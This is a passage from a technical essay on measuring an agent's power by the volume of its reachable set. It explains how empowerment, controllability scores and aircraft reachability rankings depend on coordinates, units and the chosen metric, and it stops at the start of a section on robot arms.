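# Reachable-set volume as a measure of power, and how it depends on coordinates and metric

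## What a reachable set is, and why its size depends on how states are described

Reachable-set volume measures how much an agent can bring about. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a driver, a robot, or a program that steers a drone. To compute the measure, one works out every situation the agent could produce from its current one within a fixed time, then measures the size of that collection. Control engineers, roboticists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards) use measures of this kind, and economists have an analogue in the size of a consumer's budget set. The intuition behind all of them is that an agent with more options has more power.

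If the possible situations form a finite list, the size of a reachable set is the number of situations in it. In most physical systems, quantities such as position, speed and temperature vary continuously, so the size of a set is a length, an area or a volume. That size depends on which numbers we use to describe the situations, and the laws of motion do not single out any particular choice. Two people can therefore agree on everything two agents are able to do and still disagree about which agent has more power, just because they describe the situations with different numbers.

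### States, controls and horizons

Consider a car in an empty car park. Its *state* is a list of real numbers that fully describes the system at one moment. The list contains two numbers for the car's position and an angle for its heading, plus its speed if that cannot change instantly. The *controls* are what the driver may do with the wheel and pedals. The *horizon* is the time allowed, say five seconds. The *reachable set* is the set of all states the driver can bring about from the starting state, within the horizon and with the permitted controls. A *power score* is any number assigned to a state or an agent to express how much it can bring about, and the volume of the reachable set is one candidate.

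LaValle (2020), in *Time-limited reachable set*, defines the reachable set R(x₀, U, t) as every state x₁ that a system starting at x₀ can occupy at some moment t′ between 0 and t, using some control history in the permitted collection U. For a point that can move across a plane in any direction at a speed of at most one, this set is a disc of radius t, with area πt². A car's reachable set is three-dimensional, since the same parking space with the car facing the other way is a different state, though drawings usually show only a patch of ground. To account for obstacles, LaValle (2020), in *Reachable set*, removes from U every control history that would drive the system into one and keeps the states that the remaining histories can reach.

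The definition covers every moment up to the horizon, so extra time never removes a state from the set. If it covered only the final moment, a car that could not stop would lose the nearby states as the horizon grew.

### Counting works in a finite world

Suppose first that the list of states is finite and that each action has exactly one outcome. The natural score is then the number of reachable states, and *empowerment*, a well-known measure of control, reduces to the logarithm of that count. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the reduction in *Empowerment*. The information that the actions A carry about the later observation S is H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S) is the entropy of S (the average uncertainty about it, in bits) and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the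 action is known. Because each action has only one outcome, H(S|A) is zero, and the agent transmits the most information by choosing its actions so that all reachable outcomes are equally likely. With N reachable outcomes, the entropy, and therefore the empowerment, is log₂ N.

Their first illustration is a maze on a grid, in which the agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. Five moves give 5⁵ = 3,125 different action sequences, but many of them end on the same square. On an open, unbounded grid, 61 squares lie within five steps, so the score is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. In the corner of a large empty room, only 21 squares are that close, so the score falls to about 4.4 bits.

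This score is trustworthy because it does not depend on the squares' names. Numbering the squares in a different order or labeling them with letters does not change the count, which is still 61.

### Why a count fails in a continuum

Counting states doesn't work in a continuum, because any stretch of line contains infinitely many points. A long stretch doesn't even contain more points than a short one, since multiplying by ten pairs every point between 0 and 1 with exactly one point between 0 and 10. Empowerment has the same problem. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent can transmit an unlimited amount of information if it can choose any real number as its action and its sensors return that number without noise, since the decimals of a real number never end. Daubt and Redder (2026) point out in *C-STEP* that the score is then infinite at every state, and so useless for comparing states.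 Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) run into a related problem in *The Geometry of Empowerment* with scores based on how long an agent takes to reach a state, because the chance of landing on one exact state in a continuum is zero.

An obvious remedy is to lay a grid over the space and count cells. Let the cells have side ε in each of n dimensions. A set of volume V then covers roughly V/εⁿ cells, and the logarithm of the count is roughly

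log V − n log ε.

As the grid becomes finer, the second term grows without limit, which is the same infinity as in the previous paragraph. But this term is the same for every set, so it cancels when two sets are compared, leaving the difference between the logarithms of their volumes. Volume is therefore the natural replacement for the count. Daubt and Redder arrive at it from information theory and define their score for deterministic systems as the logarithm of the reachable set's volume. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) also interprets empowerment as the largest achievable volume of final states, and equates this with the number of options open to the agent.

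Equating volume with options, however, hides a choice about where to put the grid lines. Salge and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while an observer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can step to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. From 1.0 it can step to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore seems to have one bit of control at 1.5 and none at 1.0, even though the line is the same everywhere.

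A finer grid removes that artefact, but it doesn't settle whether the cells should have equal widths, or in which coordinates those widths should be equal. A grid with equal cells approximates volume only in the coordinates in which it was drawn. Salge and colleagues also describe a method that varies the cell widths so that each cell holds about the same number of observations, and they warn that the same cells must then be used throughout a comparison. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly requires anyone who compares systems by their empowerment to report the resolution or the noise model and hold it fixed. This is sound advice because it keeps each comparison consistent, but two researchers who fix different grids may still rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

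### What a change of coordinates does to volume

A *reparameterization* is a smooth, invertible relabelling of the same states by new coordinates, such as describing a position by distance and bearing instead of by two map coordinates. The effect on ordinary (Lebesgue) volume follows from looking at a very small cube. Under a relabelling φ, the cube becomes a small, slightly slanted box, and the volume of the box is the volume of the cube times a factor |det Dφ(x)|. Here Dφ(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones at the point x, and its determinant is the *Jacobian determinant*. Adding up all the small boxes gives the rule for a whole set A:

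new volume of A = ∫ over A of |det Dφ(x)| dx.

If the relabelling is linear, φ(x) = Mx, the factor is |det M| everywhere, so it comes out of the integral and multiplies every volume equally. Rankings and ratios of volumes stay the same. For example, recording the car's heading in degrees instead of radians multiplies every volume by about 57.3. If a score takes the logarithm of the volume, the relabelling adds a constant to it, which can change the score's sign but not the order. This is much of the reason volume works well as a measure for linear control systems, where a matrix called the controllability Gramian describes the reachable set.

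The protection extends only to sets that have the full dimension of the state space. If one robot can slide 2 metres along a rail but cannot turn, and another can turn through 1 radian but cannot slide, each reachable set is a line segment in the plane of position and heading. Both segments have zero area, so area cannot rank them. Length can, but the ranking depends on the units. The sliding robot's segment is longer in metres and radians (2 against 1) but shorter in metres and degrees (2 against 57.3). A change of units can also reverse rankings by scores built on distances.

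With a nonlinear relabelling, the factor generally varies from place to place, so the ranking of even full-dimensional sets by size can change. For example, the intervals [1, 3] and [10, 13] have lengths 2 and 3, so the second is larger. If we describe the same points by the natural logarithm of x, the intervals become [0, 1.10] and [2.30, 2.56], with lengths 1.10 and 0.26, and the first is more than four times as large as the second. This *ranking reversal* happens without any change in what either agent can do. It occurs because the Jacobian factor, 1/x, is between 1/3 and 1 on the first interval but at most 1/10 on the second.

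Neither description is perverse. Let x be the frequency of a tone in hundreds of hertz, and let two simple instruments cover 100 to 300 hertz and 1,000 to 1,300 hertz. An engineer who allots radio or telephone bandwidth would count hertz and prefer the second. A musician would count octaves, and finds about 1.6 of them in the first instrument and 0.4 in the second. (Octaves use logarithms to base 2, but changing the base only multiplies all lengths by a constant.)

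Some nonlinear changes of coordinates leave the ranking of reachable sets by volume unchanged. For example, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) bends straight lines into parabolas, but its Jacobian determinant is 1 everywhere, so it preserves every area. A nonlinear change can alter the ranking only if it scales volume by different factors in different places.

### Coordinates and metric

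It is tempting to conclude that volume is hopelessly relative to notation. That is not quite right, since there is a way of computing it that gives the same answer in any notation. It requires a *metric*: a rule that assigns a length to each small change of state, and through it fixes distances and volumes. One writes the rule as a matrix G, which may vary from state to state, and the squared length of a small change dx is dxᵀG dx. The volume of a set A is then

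∫ over A of √(det G(x)) dx.

A relabelling with derivative matrix J also changes the entries of G, because a small displacement must keep the same length when its description changes. The new matrix is J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, so the square root of the determinant is divided by |det J|. The coordinate volume of each small cell is multiplied by |det J|, so the two factors cancel.

The intervals show this cancellation. If length means ordinary length in x, then G = 1 in that coordinate. In the coordinate u = ln x, the same metric has G = e²ᵘ, and the length of the first interval is the integral of eᵘ from 0 to 1.10, which is 2, as before. If ratios matter instead, then G = 1 in u and G = 1/x² in x, and the first interval has length 1.10 in either coordinate.

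| Metric | Lengths of [1, 3] and [10, 13], computed in x | The same, computed in ln x |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in x count equally | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Equal ratios of x count equally | 1.10 and 0.26 | 1.10 and 0.26 |

The columns agree but the rows do not, so an unstated change of metric reversed the ranking. Taking logarithms and still computing plain lengths replaces the first metric with the second. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) reaches the same diagnosis for neural network training, where some quantities appear to depend on how one writes down a network's parameters. It argues that this dependence arises only when a calculation leaves out a metric that was implicitly assumed from the start.

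So the metric makes the volume independent of coordinates, but the volume then depends on the metric. In some sciences that is a worthwhile trade. *Quantum cosmology* (2015) likewise distinguishes the coordinate volume of a region of space from the volume defined by a metric, and notes that in general relativity the metric is a physical field, so the volume it defines can be measured. The G in a power score can't be measured. The equations of motion determine which states a robot can reach, but not whether a metre of travel is worth more or less than a quarter turn, so someone has to choose the relative weights.

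The *Euclidean metric*, the default, treats every coordinate, in its given unit, as equally important everywhere. A *task-weighted metric* assigns greater length to changes that matter more for a stated purpose. For parking in a garage, it would give more length to changes in heading, since a few degrees can decide whether the car fits. An *information-geometric metric* measures how well an observer could tell two states apart through noise, so the noise in the system determines the weights.

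Two defensible choices of geometry can give measures of power that differ without limit. Ji and colleagues argue that the appropriate geometry for empowerment is based on distinguishability, not on the Euclidean metric on states. But they also prove that distinguishability may have little to do with usefulness. For any number K and any distance ε, however small, there is a world with continuous states in which an agent has K distinct behaviours whose outcomes all lie within ε of one another. As K grows, the information that the agent can transmit increases without bound, so the agent counts as more and more powerful by the standard of distinguishability. Yet if rewards vary only gradually from state to state, all K behaviours earn almost the same reward.

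A volume does not use everything in G. It depends only on the determinant, that is, on a single positive weight at each state. In two dimensions, a metric that doubles all lengths in one direction and halves them in the other has the same determinant as the Euclidean metric, and it gives the same areas but quite different distances. For questions about volume, choosing a metric therefore comes down to choosing a *density*: a positive function that fixes how much each region counts. (Any smooth positive density will do, since one can always find a metric that produces it.)

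### What no choice can change

Some comparisons do not depend on the density. If the reachable set A lies inside the reachable set B, then B is at least as large as A, because the size of B is the size of A plus the size of the part of B outside A, which cannot be negative. B is strictly larger if the sizes are finite, the part outside A contains an open region (a small ball of states, say), and every open region has positive weight. This holds for every metric and in every coordinate system.

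Such *nested sets* are common, because any change that adds controls without taking any away produces them. LaValle compares a car that can only drive forward with one that also has a reverse gear. The second car can do everything the first can, so its reachable set contains the first car's for any horizon. It can also move sideways through small back-and-forth manoeuvres, as in parallel parking, so its reachable set grows in all directions from the start, however short the time. Extending the horizon or removing an obstacle also produces a reachable set that contains the original. In each of these cases, we can tell which agent can do more without computing a volume.

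Now suppose that the sets are not nested, and that each contains an open region that the other lacks. Then some smooth relabelling makes A the larger, and another makes B the larger. In one dimension the relabelling is easy to write down. Choose an interval [a, b] that contains both sets, and a positive density f on it whose total is b − a. Teixeira (2016), in *Dacorogna-Moser theorem on the Jacobian determinant equation with control of support*, gives the map:

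φ(x) = a + ∫ from a to x of f(t) dt.

The derivative of φ is f, which is positive, so φ is strictly increasing and therefore invertible. It also fixes both endpoints. By the change-of-variables rule, the new length of any set is the integral of f over that set. Concentrating f on the region that only one set contains therefore makes that set longer than the other.

The intervals [1, 3] and [10, 13] both lie inside [0, 14]. Let f be 6.4 on [1, 3] and 0.1 on the rest of [0, 14], so that it integrates to 12.8 + 1.2 = 14 as required. In the new coordinate, [1, 3] has length 12.8 and [10, 13] has length 0.3. If f is instead 4.3 on [10, 13] and 0.1 elsewhere, the lengths are 0.2 and 12.9. Smoothing the jumps in f makes the map smooth and barely changes these lengths.

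In higher dimensions one cannot construct a suitable map by integrating from left to right, but Moser (1965) proved that one exists in *On the volume elements on a manifold*. Bruveris, Michor and colleagues (2018), in *Moser's theorem on manifolds with corners*, state the theorem for compact spaces, where a smooth relabelling can turn any smooth positive density into any other with the same total. The proof treats the density as a fluid. It mixes the old and new densities in proportions that shift gradually from all old to all new. Every mixture is positive, and a velocity field carries the fluid from each mixture to the next. Following the flow from beginning to end gives the relabelling. Teixeira's version is convenient here because it applies to any bounded, connected open region of ordinary n-dimensional space. If f equals 1 near the edge of the region, the map moves nothing there, so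 the new coordinates can match the old ones everywhere outside. One can therefore draw a large ball around two bounded reachable sets and reverse their order by volume without changing how any state outside the ball is described.

Comparisons of power depend less on arbitrary choices when the number of states is finite. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) measure a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. The score depends on the chosen distribution of rewards, and a distribution concentrated on a dead end gives the dead end the highest score. Still, they prove that if the options at one state contain a *copy* of the options at another (the same structure with the states renamed), even if they don't contain those options themselves, the first state scores at least as high for most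 distributions. The proof relies on the fact that renaming the items on a finite list cannot change its length. Smoothly relabelling a continuum can change the length of an interval. Both [10, 13] and [1.4, 1.5] are copies of [1, 3], and every interval contains copies of every other.

Comparing the volumes of sets that are not nested can still be informative. The relabelling above weights some states 64 times as heavily as others, and it is reasonable to ask what justifies that. Suppose we can argue that no state under consideration should count more than k times as much as any other. Set aside the overlap, which counts equally for both agents. If the part that only A can reach has more than k times the volume of the part that only B can reach, A stays ahead under every permitted weighting. The intervals [1, 3] and [10, 13] fail this test for any k of 1.5 or more, and the logarithm's weights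 vary by a factor of 13 over the two intervals. A thousandfold advantage in volume would survive that much variation.

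## Linear systems, from a moving point to networks and aircraft

### A point on a line

A point can move along an infinite line at a speed of at most 1. If it starts at x, it can reach every position from x − 1 to x + 1 within a time horizon of 1. This interval has length 2 for every x, so an agent that seeks the largest reachable set has no reason to move.

If we instead label the same positions by y = eˣ, the reachable interval runs from eˣ⁻¹ to eˣ⁺¹, and its length is (e − 1/e)eˣ, or about 2.35eˣ. This length grows towards the right, so the same agent would run right forever. With y = −e⁻ˣ, which also increases from left to right, the length is about 2.35e⁻ˣ, and the agent would run left forever. All three cases have the same line, speed limit and goal, and differ only in how the positions are labelled.

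All three labels have ordinary uses. Suppose x is the natural logarithm of a household's savings, and the household can multiply or divide its savings by at most e in a given period. Then eˣ is the savings in dollars, and −e⁻ˣ is minus one divided by the savings, a formula economists sometimes use for the welfare a sum of money brings its owner. Rich households have the widest range of reachable outcomes when outcomes are measured in dollars, but poor households have the widest range when they are measured in welfare.

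### Why all starts tie in a linear system

The moving point is the simplest example of a *linear system*, whose state x changes at the rate

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x is a list of n numbers, u is the list of controls, and A and B are fixed matrices. A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the controls push it. For the moving point, A = 0 and B = 1. The state at time T is

x(T) = e^(AT) x₀ + ∫ from 0 to T of e^(A(T−t)) B u(t) dt.

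The first term depends only on the start x₀, and the second only on the controls. A different start therefore shifts the whole set of states that the system can occupy at time T, without changing its size or shape, as long as the limits on the controls are the same everywhere. (This section counts only the states reachable at exactly time T. LaValle's definition also admits earlier moments, and for a system that drifts, the size of that larger set can depend on the start.)

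So in coordinates where the system is linear, an agent can't use volume to decide where to go. Volume is still useful for comparing systems, such as two sets of motors or two airframes.

### The Gramian and its ellipsoid

To get a finite reachable set, we have to limit the controls. A common choice is to limit their energy, the integral of |u|² over time, to one unit. The *controllability Gramian* then describes everything the system can reach:

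W = ∫ from 0 to T of e^(At) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt.

If W is invertible, the least energy that takes the system from the zero state to a state y in time T is yᵀW⁻¹y. The states reachable with at most one unit of energy therefore form the ellipsoid yᵀW⁻¹y ≤ 1. The half-lengths of its axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W.

The ellipsoid is the image of the unit ball under W^(1/2), because yᵀW⁻¹y = |z|² when y = W^(1/2)z. Multiplying by W^(1/2) scales volume by the determinant of that matrix, √(det W). The ellipsoid's volume is therefore Vₙ√(det W), where Vₙ is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. *Extension of Controllability Score to Infinite-Dimensional Systems* (Nakabe and Sato, 2025) uses this formula.

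For example, the state of a cart on a rail, controlled only by its acceleration, consists of position and velocity. The entries of W are T³/3 for position, T for velocity and T²/2 off the diagonal, so det W = T⁴/12 and the area is about 0.91T². A single control fills a two-dimensional region because changes in velocity then change the position.

The size of the reachable set also depends on the kind of limit. With one unit of energy, the moving point can reach an interval of length 2√T, whereas with a speed limit of 1 the length is 2T. The two lengths are equal only at T = 1.

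### Two scores for the nodes of a network

Some linear systems have no physical controls. In a model of a brain, for example, each coordinate may be the activity of one region, and A says how the regions influence one another. Sato and Terasaki (2022), in *Controllability scores for selecting control nodes of large-scale network systems*, ask which nodes of such a network matter most for steering it. They attach an imaginary input to every node and divide a fixed budget among them. Node i receives a share pᵢ, its input has strength √pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The Gramian is then a weighted sum,

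W(p) = p₁W₁ + … + pₙWₙ,

where Wᵢ is the Gramian for a full-strength input at node i alone. Each of their two scores is a list of shares that is best by some criterion:

- The *volumetric controllability score* (VCS) maximizes log det W(p), and with it the volume of the ellipsoid.
- The *average-energy controllability score* (AECS) minimizes the trace of W(p)⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries. Divided by n, this is the least energy needed to reach a target, averaged over all targets at distance 1 from the zero state.

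A node with a larger share counts as more important. The definition that uses "distance 1" requires a metric, while the volumetric score requires only a way to compare volumes.

The effect of this difference appears in Sato (2026), in *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design*. Suppose that new coordinates x̃ are related to the old ones by x = Sx̃, where S is an invertible matrix. The new Gramian is S⁻¹W(S⁻¹)ᵀ, and the logarithm of its determinant is

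log det W(p) − 2 log |det S|.

The second term does not contain p, so the shares that maximize the old expression also maximize the new one. The volumetric score is therefore the same in all linear coordinates.

For the average-energy score, Sato gives a counterexample with two nodes that do not influence each other or change by themselves (A = 0). Then W(p) is a diagonal matrix with entries Tp₁ and Tp₂, and the quantity to minimize is (1/p₁ + 1/p₂)/T. The best shares are (1/2, 1/2). If we rescale the coordinates by x₁ = s₁x̃₁ and x₂ = s₂x̃₂, the quantity becomes (s₁²/p₁ + s₂²/p₂)/T, and the best shares become

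(s₁/(s₁ + s₂), s₂/(s₁ + s₂)).

Suppose both coordinates are in metres and we convert the first to kilometres, so that s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 1. The average-energy score changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.999, 0.001), because a target one unit away along the first coordinate is now a kilometre away instead of a metre, and reaching it takes a million times as much energy. The volumetric score maximizes the product p₁p₂, so it remains (0.5, 0.5).

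The change of units breaks a tie in this example, but it can also reverse a ranking. One case is a chain in which node 1 drives node 2 and both decay at rate 1. Using the Gramian that Sato and Terasaki give for this network over an unlimited horizon, we get a volumetric score of (0.67, 0.33) and an average-energy score of (0.58, 0.42). Both rank node 1, the upstream node, first. If we double the unit for node 2, which halves its numerical values, the volumetric score stays the same, but the average-energy score becomes (0.39, 0.61) and ranks node 2 first.

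Statisticians have long known the same contrast from the design of experiments. There the shares are the fractions of trials run under each condition, and the matrix measures how much information the trials give about the unknown parameters. A D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of that matrix, does not depend on the parameters' units, while an A-optimal design, which minimizes the trace of the inverse, generally does. Sato shows that the two network scores are solutions to problems of the same algebraic form as these.

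The volumetric score is independent of the units of the states but not of the units of the inputs. As Sato points out, each share belongs to an input in the original description. If someone halves the unit for node 2 and then attaches new inputs of standard strength in the new coordinates, the input at node 2 is half as strong as before. In the chain, this changes the volumetric score from (0.67, 0.33) to (1, 0). A shared budget already assumes that a unit of input at one node is comparable to a unit at another.

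### Volume against average energy

The same disagreement arises when we compare two whole systems. Suppose one has a diagonal Gramian with entries 9 and 0.5, so its reachable set is a narrow ellipse extending 3 units along coordinate 1 and 0.71 along coordinate 2. The other has a diagonal Gramian with entries 2 and 2, so its reachable set is a disc of radius 1.41. The table compares the two systems before and after a change of units that multiplies coordinate 2 by 3, such as a conversion from yards to feet.

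| | Narrow ellipse | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 6.66 | 6.28 |
| Trace of W⁻¹ (lower is better) | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| Area, coordinate 2 multiplied by 3 | 19.99 | 18.85 |
| Trace of W⁻¹, coordinate 2 multiplied by 3 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The ellipse's area is 6 percent larger than the disc's in any units. The disc's system needs less energy on average at first, because the ellipse's system needs two units of energy to move one unit along coordinate 2. After the conversion, moving one unit in that direction no longer takes much energy, and the ellipse's system has the lower average. Any conversion factor above about 1.97 reverses the energy ranking in this way.

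Volume is not clearly the better score, because it doesn't reflect how hard each node is to move. Another of Sato's examples has two separate nodes. Node 1 keeps any push it receives, while node 2 decays at rate 1. The determinant of W(p) is p₁p₂ times a number that depends only on the horizon, so the volumetric score is (1/2, 1/2) for every horizon. The average-energy score gives node 1 a share of 0.40 at T = 1 and 0.07 at T = 100, because most of the budget goes to the node that is harder to move. Making a node harder to move, like measuring it in a larger unit, only multiplies the determinant by a constant, which doesn't change the volumetric score.

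In *Uniqueness Analysis of Controllability Scores and Their Application to Brain Networks*, Sato and Kawamura (2024) prove that equal shares also maximize the volume for a large class of networks: those in which A is symmetric, meaning that any two nodes influence each other equally. In a ten-node example of this kind, every node has a volumetric score of 0.1. The average-energy score is much more informative, ranging from 0.047 for a node with one neighbour to 0.161 for a node with six.

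Sato and Kawamura also apply both scores to networks built from real brain data. The average-energy score tends to be high for regions associated with cognition and movement, and the volumetric score for regions associated with the senses and emotion. The dependence on units is a weak objection to the average-energy score here, because all the coordinates measure the same kind of quantity. It is natural to use one unit for all of them, and changing that unit multiplies every trace by the same constant. The choice between the scores then depends on whether one cares about the volume of reachable states or the energy needed to reach a typical one.

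### Errors in the model

A network's matrix A usually comes from data, so it also matters that small errors in A don't change the scores much. Yamada and Sato (2026), in *Robustness of controllability scores for stable linear network systems*, prove a bound for systems that settle down when left alone. If the absolute changes to the entries of A add up to d, no node's share changes by more than Kd, where the constant K depends on the original network and on the score. A node that leads another by more than 2Kd therefore stays ahead.

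Because K covers the worst case, the bound can greatly overstate the effect of a particular error. Yamada and Sato also derive a first-order prediction of how the shares respond when a given link weakens. The prediction is good for small errors in a link's strength but not for a link that may not exist. They tested it on nine random networks of 100 nodes each. When a link lost 1 percent of its strength or less, the median error of the prediction was below 0.6 percent. When they deleted the link, the median error was between 22 and 73 percent, depending on the model and the score, and the worst was 650 percent.

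The volumetric score is independent of units, but it isn't always more robust than the average-energy score. Yamada and Sato analyse two nodes joined by a weak link. If both nodes decay at the same rate, the average-energy score responds half as strongly as the volumetric score when the link weakens. If the node that sends the influence decays more than about 5.8 times as fast as the one that receives it, the average-energy score responds more strongly. The bound also depends on units, because rescaling the coordinates changes the off-diagonal entries of A, and therefore d and K.

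### Why the protection stops at linear changes

A nonlinear change of coordinates generally multiplies volume by a factor that varies from state to state, so the factor no longer drops out of the volumetric score. The change also bends the ellipsoids into other shapes, and reachable sets from different starting states may no longer have equal volumes, as happened when we relabelled the moving point's positions by eˣ.

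One could reply, with some merit, that a linear system ought to be described in coordinates that keep it linear. If the system is *controllable*, meaning that the controls can eventually move the state in every direction, the only smooth relabellings that keep its equation in the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu are linear changes, possibly combined with a shift. Such a relabelling must turn every column of B, AB, A²B and so on into a constant vector. These columns span the whole space in a controllable system, so the derivative matrix of the relabelling must be constant. Linear dynamics therefore nearly determine a volume, up to a constant factor.

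But the form of the equation describes only how states change, not which states are worth reaching. The household's savings follow a linear equation in logarithms, but what the household can buy depends on the amount in dollars. If some states count more than others, even a comparison that holds under every linear change of coordinates can fail. The narrow ellipse and the disc overlap in an area of about 3.72, leaving 2.94 covered only by the ellipse and 2.56 covered only by the disc. If the states that only the disc covers count 1.2 times as much as the rest, the disc comes out ahead.

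Many linear models approximate a nonlinear system near some operating point. Over a small enough region, every smooth change of coordinates is nearly linear, so a clear difference in volume between two designs at the same operating point remains in almost any smooth coordinates. Comparisons between different operating points can change with the coordinates. In the coordinate eˣ, for example, the moving point's reachable interval over a very short horizon h has a length of about 2heˣ, which still depends on the starting position x.

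### An aircraft shaped for its reachable set

Engineers have begun to use reachable volume to choose the shape of an aircraft. Nguyen, Orndorff and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Design Optimization for Aircraft Maneuverability*, study a blended-wing-body airliner, in which the fuselage merges smoothly into the wings. They consider only motion in the vertical plane. The state has four coordinates:

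- airspeed, in metres per second;
- angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air), in radians;
- pitch rate (how fast the nose is rising or falling), in radians per second;
- pitch angle, in radians.

The controls are the throttle and the elevator, a movable surface at the rear. The elevator can turn by at most 30 degrees either way, and the throttle runs from zero to full. These limits apply to the size of the controls rather than their energy, so the reachable set is generally not an ellipsoid. For each candidate shape, Nguyen and colleagues replace the equations of flight with a linear approximation around level flight at 200 metres per second. For each of many directions in the four-dimensional state space, they then compute the controls that push the state as far as possible in that direction. These controls always hold the throttle and the elevator at one limit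 or the other, switching between them as needed. They estimate the volume of the reachable set as that of the smallest convex body containing all the resulting endpoints. Since the true reachable set is convex and contains the endpoints, the estimate cannot exceed the true volume, apart from rounding errors.

An optimizer then varied five dimensions of the aircraft in three runs. The first maximized the volume of the reachable set. The second maximized the set's *extent* along one axis, meaning the length of its projection onto that axis. The third maximized volume while requiring the extent to be at least 80 percent larger than in the initial design. All three runs gave the same values for four dimensions and differed only in the length of the outer wing.

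| Design | Outer wing length per side | Settling time | Lift divided by drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 12 m | 8.80 s | 31.1 |
| Largest volume | 16.6 m | 4.36 s | 28.5 |
| Largest extent | 20 m | 5.79 s | 27.1 |
| Largest volume with required extent | 18.7 m | 3.77 s | between 27.1 and 28.5 |

The settling times come from a simulation of the full nonlinear equations, in which the aircraft levels off after a climb. All three optimized designs settled much faster than the initial one and used at least 70 percent less elevator effort. This suggests that the reachable set of the linear model captures something useful about manoeuvrability. But the optimized designs overshot the target pitch angle by more and needed more power in level flight.

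In the volume run, the volume rose from 0.0262 to 0.546, a factor of about 21. Changing the units of the four coordinates cannot change that ratio. A nonlinear change of coordinates can give some states more weight than others, but the optimized design would still have the larger volume if no state counted more than 20 times as much as another, even if the two reachable sets had no states in common. The volumes of the two optimized designs are much closer. The design with a required extent has a volume of 0.445, and without knowing how far the two sets overlap, we can be sure which is larger only if no state counts more than about 1.2 times as much as another. The design with a required extent settled faster than the one with the largest volume.

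A change of units can alter which design has the greatest extent along an axis that mixes coordinates, but not which has the greatest volume. Nguyen and colleagues chose their axis to prevent the lopsidedness that the volume run had produced in the plane of pitch rate and pitch angle. The axis adds −0.42 times the pitch rate, in radians per second, to 0.91 times the pitch angle, in radians. If the pitch rate were measured in degrees per second with the same coefficients, it would weigh 57 times as much, the axis would be almost purely one of pitch rate, and the best wing length could change. An axis along a single coordinate avoids this problem, because a change of units multiplies every design's extent by the same factor. When Nguyen and colleagues maximized the extent along pitch angle alone, they obtained the same 16.6-metre wing as in the volume run. The gap between 16.6 and 20 metres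 therefore reflects the particular mixture of pitch rate and pitch angle, not a general conflict between volume and extent.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried an older method that uses the eigenvalues of the Gramian. To improve control of the pitch angle, it maximizes the two eigenvalues whose directions are closest to pitch angle, minus the other two. The resulting aircraft took 9.65 seconds to settle, longer than the initial design. They attribute this to the elevator, which stayed at its limit through the first part of the manoeuvre. Another weakness is that the method's choice of wing may depend on the units, because the eigenvalues of a matrix that mixes metres per second with radians change when the units do.

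### Sets with no volume

All the reachable sets compared so far had the full dimension of the state space. If the controls cannot move the state in every direction, at least one eigenvalue of W is zero, the ellipsoid is flat, and its volume is zero, however far the system can go in the other directions. A system whose Gramian is diagonal with entries 1,000,000 and 0 can reach 1,000 units along one coordinate, but by volume it ranks below a system with entries 0.01 and 0.01, which can reach only a tenth of a unit in any direction.

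Flat sets have to be compared by length or area, and a change of units can reverse the ranking, as it did for the sliding and turning robots in the previous section. Parallel segments keep their ranking, because a linear change of coordinates multiplies their lengths by the same factor. The same is true of areas in parallel planes, but areas in planes that aren't parallel can change rank. Suppose one machine can reach an area of 6 in the plane of coordinates 1 and 2, and another can reach an area of 5 in the plane of coordinates 1 and 3. Halving the unit of coordinate 3 doubles the second area to 10 and reverses the ranking.

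Comparing the sizes of reachable sets is meaningless when the sets differ in dimension, because 3 metres is neither more nor less than 2 square metres. Yet an older score for network nodes is used to compare such sets. A node's score is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of its Gramian, computed for an input at that node alone. Sato and Terasaki compute it for a stable ten-node network. Node 5 influences no other node, so its reachable set is a segment, and its score is 0.511. Node 4 has a two-dimensional reachable set and a score of −0.768, so it ranks below node 5.

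Halving the unit of every coordinate doubles all the coordinate values and makes each eigenvalue four times as large, which adds log 4, or about 1.386, to the score for each dimension of the set. Node 5 rises to 1.897 and node 4 to 2.005, so node 4 now ranks above node 5, even though all the coordinates changed by the same factor. Node 7, whose reachable set has nine dimensions, comes last in the original units, with a score of −100.395, but first when the unit is 10,000 times smaller. The volumetric score avoids this problem because it divides one budget among all the nodes and always measures a set of full dimension. It gives node 7 the largest share, 0.361, and node 5 a share of zero.

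Volume can also vanish when the state space has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for a heated metal rod, whose state is the temperature at every point along it. Nakabe and Sato show that the eigenvalues of the Gramian then shrink towards zero, and the logarithm of their product diverges to minus infinity. They therefore multiply only the n largest eigenvalues, for a chosen n, which gives the volume of the largest n-dimensional slice along the ellipsoid's own axes. But n is arbitrary, and using only some of the directions makes the score depend on units again. For example, with n = 1, the narrow ellipse scores 9 and the disc 2, but if we multiply coordinate 2 by 5, the ellipse scores 12.5 and the disc 50.

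## Robot arms and the volume of possible hand movements

Turning a robot's shoulder by one degree moves its hand a long way if the arm is stretched out and hardly at all if the arm is folded. The relation between joint angles and hand position is therefore nonlinear. In any given posture, though, the hand's velocity depends linearly on the joint velocities, so roboticists can draw an ellipsoid like the one in the previous section for each posture. They run into difficulties when they compare postures that put the hand in different places.

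### The ellipse of hand velocities

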